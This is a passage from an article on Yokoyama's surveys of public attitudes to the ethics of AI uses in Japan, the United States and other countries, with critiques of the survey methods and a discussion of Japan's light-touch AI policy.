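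These percentages are each trait's share of the total contribution to the trees' predictions, so they do not mean that country explains 30.7% of what people think. They also don't show the direction of a relationship, though Yokoyama's slides add that on weapons, older people and those who knew more about AI were more opposed. A trait with low importance may still be relevant. Hartwig and colleagues point out that the quiz score may already capture the effect of education. The measure also tends to favour traits that a tree can split at many points, such as age, over those with only two values, such as gender.

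To make the trees more stable, the team kept only answers of 1, 2, 6 and 7, which removed about 60% of the data. They checked that this did not change the main results. But the filtering removed more Japanese than American respondents, as the weapons example shows, and the ranking describes people with strong opinions.

Most trees correctly predicted 70–90% of the answers in the tenth of the data set aside for testing. The weapons tree scored 85% there, but the counts at the ends of its branches show that it correctly sorted only 72% of the people used to build it. A tree rarely does better on new people, so the 85% is probably partly due to chance in a small test group.

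The three-question multiple-choice quiz on AI has aged more than the rest of the survey. In Japan, 49% of respondents answered every question correctly, compared with 28% in the United States. One question asked what AI could do "as of today", and the intended answer was evidently that it understands and interprets human languages. Another option, that it develops software on its own, was wrong in 2020 but is easy to defend now. Hartwig and colleagues acknowledged that such questions are hard to write in a fast-moving field and wanted a better scale of AI knowledge.

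They also used trees to shorten the questionnaire, this time predicting each answer from a person's other answers. Three items were the most informative: whether the research is ethically correct, whether it is favourable from a traditional perspective, and whether policies and laws are sufficient. As a check, they tried every set of three items in a regression, and the best sets usually had one ethical, one social and one legal item. But all 12 items correlate strongly with the total score (0.77 to 0.92), which suggests that people who dislike a use of AI rate it poorly on almost every item. The team left it to a later study to test whether three items give the same results as the full set, and said that the scale's reliability and validity needed more work.

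People's answers about one scenario poorly predicted their answers about another, and Hartwig and colleagues conclude that a general attitude to the ethics of AI research cannot be inferred from one case.

### The Octagon Measurement

The team ran a second survey in Japan on 10–14 September 2020, giving 1,029 people the same scenarios. This time the team based its questions on eight themes that Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard had found in 2020 by comparing 36 sets of AI principles: privacy, accountability for what a system does, safety and security against intruders, transparency (including whether anyone can explain a system's decisions), fairness without discrimination, human control, the professional responsibility of the people who build AI, and the promotion of human values. Respondents rated how much more attention each theme needed, from 1 (the present situation is fine) to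 5 (it needs far more). The researchers plotted each scenario's average ratings on an eight-sided chart.

Weapons caused high concern on every theme except privacy. This exception suggests that respondents distinguished between the themes, since autonomous weapons threaten life more than personal data. Older people were more concerned in all four scenarios. Women and people who knew more about AI were more concerned in some scenarios and on some themes. In the University of Tokyo's *Measuring trust in AI* (2022), Yokoyama said that earlier research on risk had found the same pattern, but she had expected AI to differ because it had become so commonplace.

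Respondents can ask for more attention with four of the five possible answers but cannot ask for less, so the scale leans towards concern. It also depends on people understanding terms such as accountability. Ikkatai, Hartwig and colleagues caution in *Octagon measurement* that the eight themes need careful explanation, and Hartwig said that many AI topics had needed more explaining than the team realised.

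### Four segments in three countries

The Octagon Measurement requires many questions, eight per scenario, and its themes are specific to AI, while the researchers wanted a measure they could also use for other technologies. In June 2021 they therefore tried the three-item ELSI score on 1,075 people in Japan, 1,095 in the United States and 1,086 in Germany, as Kavli IPMU's Japanese release of September 2022 explains. Each person responded to four scenarios, giving 13,024 sets of answers.

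Each set is a point in a space with three axes: ethics, tradition and law. The team grouped the points by K-means clustering, a method that assigns every point to the nearest of several centres and moves the centres until the groups settle. They concluded that four groups fitted best. Yokoyama's slides give a simple rule for sorting an answer:

1. If the three ratings add up to less than 10, it belongs to group 1, "Positive".
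2. If they add up to more than 16, it belongs to group 4, "Negative".
3. Otherwise, if the law rating is above 4, it belongs to group 3, "Skeptical of laws".
4. All remaining answers belong to group 2, "Less skeptical of laws".

Suppose Aiko rates crime prediction 5 on ethics, 4 on tradition and 6 on law. Her total is 15, which is in the middle range, and her law rating is above 4, so her answer goes into group 3. Ben has no particular opinion and rates it 4 on all three. His total is 12 and his law rating is not above 4, so his answer goes into group 2.

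Ben's case shows a weakness in the rule, which treats having no opinion as being fairly content with the law. In a country where people often choose the midpoint, group 2 may include many who did not want to commit themselves. The segments also classify answers rather than people, so Aiko could be in group 3 for crime prediction and group 1 for shopping. And K-means will divide any set of points, even one without natural gaps, so the segments may be convenient divisions of a continuous range of opinion.

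The clearest difference between countries was again on weapons. Ikkatai, Hartwig and colleagues (2022), in *Segmentation of ethics, legal, and social issues (ELSI) related to AI*, found more concern in Japan than in Germany or the United States. Older people were more concerned overall, and those who understood AI better were more likely to have legal concerns. On shopping, Germans had ethical concerns and Japanese had legal ones, according to the Japanese release. The result for crime prediction is less certain because the Japanese release attributes the ethical, social and legal concerns to Americans, while the English version, Asia Research News' *Researchers develop a new way to see how people feel*, attributes the greater concern to the Japanese.

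Later researchers have mostly cited this work for the way attitudes change from one use of AI to another, as *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, does with the Octagon results. *Ever heard of ethical AI* (2022), a German study, points out that when researchers supply the list of ethical problems, the answers show how people rate those problems once prompted, but give little evidence of whether the public thinks about them otherwise. Somebody who gives transparency the worst possible rating may never have considered it before. None of the surveys in the three papers had an open question that could have shown this, and Hartwig and colleagues suggested interviews or similar research as the next step.

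## Later international surveys and her views on AI policy

In the 2020 surveys people chose from fixed answers, so Yokoyama's team learned what respondents objected to but seldom why. Four surveys published in 2024 and 2025 extend that work to Argentina, Kenya, South Korea and Finland, and one asked people to explain their answers. Three of the four include questions about systems that assess people, such as job applicants.

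### Machines that judge people

The survey closest to the old design is *The relationship between the attitudes of the use of AI and diversity awareness* (2024), by Ikkatai, Itatsu, Hartwig and colleagues. They compared public concern in Japan, the United States, Germany and South Korea about four uses of AI, which her laboratory's list at Kavli IPMU labels "voice", "recruiting", "face" and "immigration". Including South Korea allowed them to compare Japan with another Asian country, which the earlier AI surveys did not do. The survey also added awareness of diversity. A system that sorts applicants or immigrants can treat a minority badly without most people noticing, so concern may depend on how alert a person is to such treatment. The traits that the team ranked in 2020, such as age and occupation, are weak indicators of that alertness.

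A group led by the Technical University of Munich ran the largest of the later surveys, with Yokoyama, Ikkatai and Hartwig among its eleven authors. Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2024) presented the results in *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Facial analysis infers what a person is like from their face, whereas facial recognition matches the face against a database to establish who they are.

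Between December 2022 and March 2023 the researchers surveyed 4,468 people online in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States. Each participant read about ImageInsight, a fictitious company whose software scans portraits. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the story, in which the software chose either advertisements for social media users or job applicants to interview. Participants then rated eight inferences the software might make: age, gender, skin colour, whether the person wears glasses, emotional expression, beauty, intelligence and trustworthiness. They rated each from 1 (strongly agree that it is justifiable) to 7 (strongly disagree) and gave their reasons in a sentence or two.

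This produced 35,579 written answers. Two researchers per country sorted samples by type of reason and resolved every disagreement through discussion. They then trained language models on 9,164 sorted answers and used them to label the whole set. The combined model scored 0.71 on a measure where 1 means no labels are missing or wrong, so the broad patterns are more reliable than the label on any single answer.

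About 43% of the answers were about whether a face is evidence for the trait at all. One participant wrote that "IQ cannot be seen just through a scan". Another 18% were about whether AI can do the task, and 17% about whether the trait matters for the advertisement or the job. A questionnaire built on the eight themes of the Octagon Measurement would probably have missed much of this, because none of the themes directly covers whether the data can reveal what the system is meant to find. This is a good reason to ask people open questions before writing the closed ones.

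People in all four countries tended to reject inferences about intelligence and trustworthiness. They mostly accepted that software can in principle detect glasses, skin colour and emotional expression, but the countries differed widely on whether inferring skin colour or beauty is reasonable. The acceptance of emotional expression contrasts with evidence, cited by Ullstein and colleagues, that the same expression can mean different things in different cultures. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses. This is stricter than the intuitions of many of the people surveyed, though none of them lived in Europe.

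Negative views were more common in the hiring version than in the advertising version in every country. The 2020 surveys had already found that attitudes depend on the use, but those scenarios differed in almost everything, including the technology and who would be harmed. Here the eight inferences were identical and respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the difference must come from what the company does with the result.

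Japanese participants were the most critical and Kenyans the most affirmative. This fits the earlier finding that Japanese respondents were more negative than Americans on nearly every question. The new comparison is harder to interpret, however, because the 2022–23 samples follow each country's own population, and these populations differ greatly in age. In 2020 the Japanese and American samples had almost the same average age.

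| Country | Participants | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1,123 | 37.4% | 25.8% |
| Japan | 1,068 | 21.2% | 44.7% |
| Kenya | 1,107 | 51.6% | 13.9% |
| United States | 1,170 | 30.1% | 35.8% |

Older people were generally more negative in the 2020 surveys, so age differences may explain part of the gap between Japan and Kenya. Comparing people of the same age across countries would help to separate the effects of age and country. Wording may also matter. The English and Japanese versions asked whether an inference was "justifiable", while the Spanish version used *razonable*, "reasonable", which is arguably easier to agree with. Ullstein and colleagues decline to attribute the country differences to national culture.

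The link between age and caution seems to extend beyond AI. Yokoyama's laboratory also surveyed people in Japan and the United States about gene editing, with scenarios ranging from designer babies to controlling malaria mosquitoes. Age was again the most influential trait, and older people were more concerned in both countries.

*Cross-National Ethical Concerns Toward AI-Based Well-Being Measurement* (2025), by Kinoshita, Furukawa, Ikkatai and Yokoyama, examines attitudes toward proposed systems that use biometric data to estimate how satisfied people feel with their lives. The researchers used the Octagon Measurement to compare concerns in Finland, Germany, Japan and the United States. The original Octagon survey had covered only Japan. People resisted uses in health care least and uses in governance most. The laboratory's Japanese summary describes the unpopular systems as leading to surveillance.

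That finding agrees with the facial analysis experiment and with the 2020 results, in which Americans objected to crime prediction more than to any other scenario. The ranking is more reliable than the amount of concern, since the Octagon scale leans towards concern. The ranking also suggests that a developer cannot treat consent to a measurement as consent to every use of it, since a person may be glad for her doctor to know that she is unhappy but not want her government to know.

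### What people know about AI's environmental cost

The fourth survey covers a harm from AI systems in general, their effect on the environment. For *Linking public awareness to RRI pathways for sustainable AI* (2025), Cho, Yokoyama and colleagues surveyed 700 people in Japan and 700 in South Korea. About 22% in Japan and 51% in South Korea said they were aware of AI's environmental consequences. The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 29-point gap. Some of the gap might reflect a difference in how readily people claim to know something, since respondents reported their own awareness and were not tested.

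Low awareness in Japan does not come from a general lack of interest in AI. The Japan Times (2025) reported a survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center in which 53% of people in Japan had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share of any country surveyed, against a median of 34%. Cho and colleagues suggest that people hear much more about AI as a tool for protecting the environment than about what it consumes.

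Men, people with higher incomes and people with more education were more likely to report awareness. In the 2020 decision trees, gender and education had barely helped predict attitudes. The two results are compatible because people can know that a problem exists without objecting to a use of AI. Knowledge alone does not seem to produce worry. South Koreans were far better informed on this point, yet Pew Research Center found that only 16% of them were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the lowest share in its survey.

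Yokoyama concludes that Japan must spread the information before the public can take part in responsible research and innovation. This is close to the deficit model, which many in her field distrust. She can reasonably reply that people cannot discuss a drawback they have never heard of, but the Korean figures suggest that information may do little more than make that discussion possible.

### The Japanese results beside a general poll

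The market research company Ipsos found more positive attitudes in Japan in its AI Monitor 2026, a general poll covering 32 countries. According to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026), 47% of people in Japan felt excited about products and services that use AI, and 31% felt anxious.

This need not contradict Yokoyama's surveys, because Ipsos asked about AI products in general, while her respondents read about a weapon or a machine that judges their faces. Hartwig and colleagues found the same contrast in 2020. People can also be excited about AI without expecting much benefit from it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* uses earlier Ipsos figures to argue that people in Japan have little confidence that AI will improve their lives, especially compared with people in China. Some views may also have changed after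 three years of using chatbots, since the facial analysis survey ended in March 2023.

### Why precaution is hard for generative AI

Yokoyama set out many of her own views on policy in slides for Japan's health ministry, which cite her writing from 2023. The precautionary principle, as she uses it there, means examining a technology's risks and dealing with them before they cause harm. She argues that this is difficult with ChatGPT and similar systems because people develop them in many places for many purposes, they move from development into use very quickly, and the whole world experiences them at the same time.

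The last and perhaps least obvious reason is that if every country receives a technology in the same month, none can prepare by watching what goes wrong in a country that adopted it earlier.

She made this argument in the newspaper Nikkei on 9 May 2023, under a headline calling for compliance with "eight AI principles". These are most likely the eight themes of the Octagon Measurement. Principles suit her diagnosis fairly well, because a company can commit to privacy or human control even if no one has predicted every way a system might fail. But they do not specify who checks that the company keeps its word, or what should happen when two principles conflict.

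Her three reasons do not rule out precaution about particular uses of AI. The EU's AI Act bans some uses and places duties on others that it classes as high-risk. Legislators do not need to know who will build emotion-reading software, for instance, or how quickly it will spread, to ban employers from using it. Yokoyama's surveys find large differences between uses, so they are better suited to this approach than to a judgement on AI as a whole. The approach also has support in Japan, where Ogawa (2024), in *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, interviewed businesses and surveyed citizens and found that both widely accept stricter rules for riskier systems.

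In the slides, Yokoyama makes two more points about what to do once a system is in use. The first is about local knowledge, which people gain by working with a technology on the spot. Yokoyama thinks researchers are prone to bias because they are surrounded by information about safety, and she cites the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset for the view that experts err because they know only their own speciality. The effects of a technology also often exceed what its makers expected, so she wants the people who use it to make proposals and to share risks as well as successes. For example, a nurse who notices that a hospital's note-taking program sometimes leaves out a dose would need somebody to tell, and other hospitals would need to hear about it. This works best for errors that people on the spot can see. If a program were slightly less accurate for one group of patients, every nurse might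 miss the problem, and it might show up only in pooled data.

Her second point is that public trust in a technology depends on trust in researchers, companies and government. She draws here on the same theory of shared values that she applied to the COVID-19 experts. In her account, many parties share responsibility. Scientists assess the risks but bear no political responsibility, while government carries out the measures and bears final responsibility. This is a clearer division of labour than Japan had after Fukushima, when she proposed Group Voice.

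It fits generative AI less well, because the slides include no comparable duty for companies, although companies are one of the three parties the public has to trust. A developer often knows things about its own system that university scientists and ministries can't easily find out. For scientists to assess the risks, somebody has to require the developer to show them the evidence.

Like her respondents, Yokoyama seems to judge AI by how it is used rather than oppose it outright. In 2023 she and Shotaro Kinoshita, later the first author of the well-being study, published a letter in *Nature*, "Large language model is a flagship for Japan". (A large language model is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) She published more letters in 2024, when she felt that generative AI needed a great deal of discussion. She and Shuo Wang asked in the title of one why academics should not "be more tolerant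 of ChatGPT in academic writing", and another letter proposed that language models may improve medical communication. The title of a letter on using AI in child abuse cases, written with Kinoshita and Kishimoto, begins with "Cautions".

### Japan's light touch

In 2026 Yokoyama analysed why Japan has historically prioritised promoting AI over regulating it, an approach she calls "light-touch AI governance". Hiroki Habuka traces a similar history in *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, an interview by the Washington think tank CSIS. He dates a major step to 2016, when the government introduced "Society 5.0", a vision of a society that merges the digital and physical worlds to promote growth and solve social problems. He names economic growth as a major motive, alongside social and cultural factors particular to Japan.

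Ichikawa (2025) compared national AI strategies announced between 2020 and 2022 and found that Japan's 2022 strategy referred to governance far less than its equivalents abroad, although Japan's communications ministry had drafted principles for AI research as early as April 2016. According to CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, two Japanese publications in early 2024 pointed towards broad new legislation, but the government then changed direction.

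Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The act aims to support the development and use of AI rather than restrict it, according to CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*. It imposes no direct penalties, but the government may publish the names of businesses that break the rules, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

Japanese AI policy may be less "light touch" in practice than in form. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts no hard law on AI in Japan, yet classes every positive provision of the government's 2026 procurement guideline as a requirement or an enforcement rule. A Japanese interviewee for the study said businesses take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A company that ignores the guidance risks losing public contracts, even without court action.

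This rests heavily on one interviewee, and it applies best to companies that want to sell to the state. A foreign developer that offers its chatbot directly to people in Japan has less reason to worry about displeasing a ministry. But if the interviewee is right about domestic firms, the guidelines the government approved in December 2025, which ask businesses for transparency and adequate safety, may have more effect than their legal status suggests.

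Yokoyama's surveys found that in 2020 the average Japanese respondent thought policies and laws were insufficient in all four scenarios. A law designed to promote AI does not obviously address that concern, even if ministries can enforce their wishes informally, because the public cannot easily see them doing so.

Either kind of national policy also faces the problem Yokoyama raised in 2023, that the technology reaches every country at once. Japan has tried to become the world's most AI-friendly country. Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, similarly warned in a speech reported in Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026) that openness cannot balance innovation and safety without global rules that include China.

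### AI and war

Yokoyama also writes essays on war, military uses and AI from what she calls "a perspective committed to peace". This commitment does not seem to have shaped the weapons scenario in her surveys, because the scenario mentioned the benefit to soldiers and, like the others, ended in a way that probably softened opposition.

She lists "Singularity", the idea that AI could surpass human intelligence, among her research keywords, but her surveys concern specific uses of AI.
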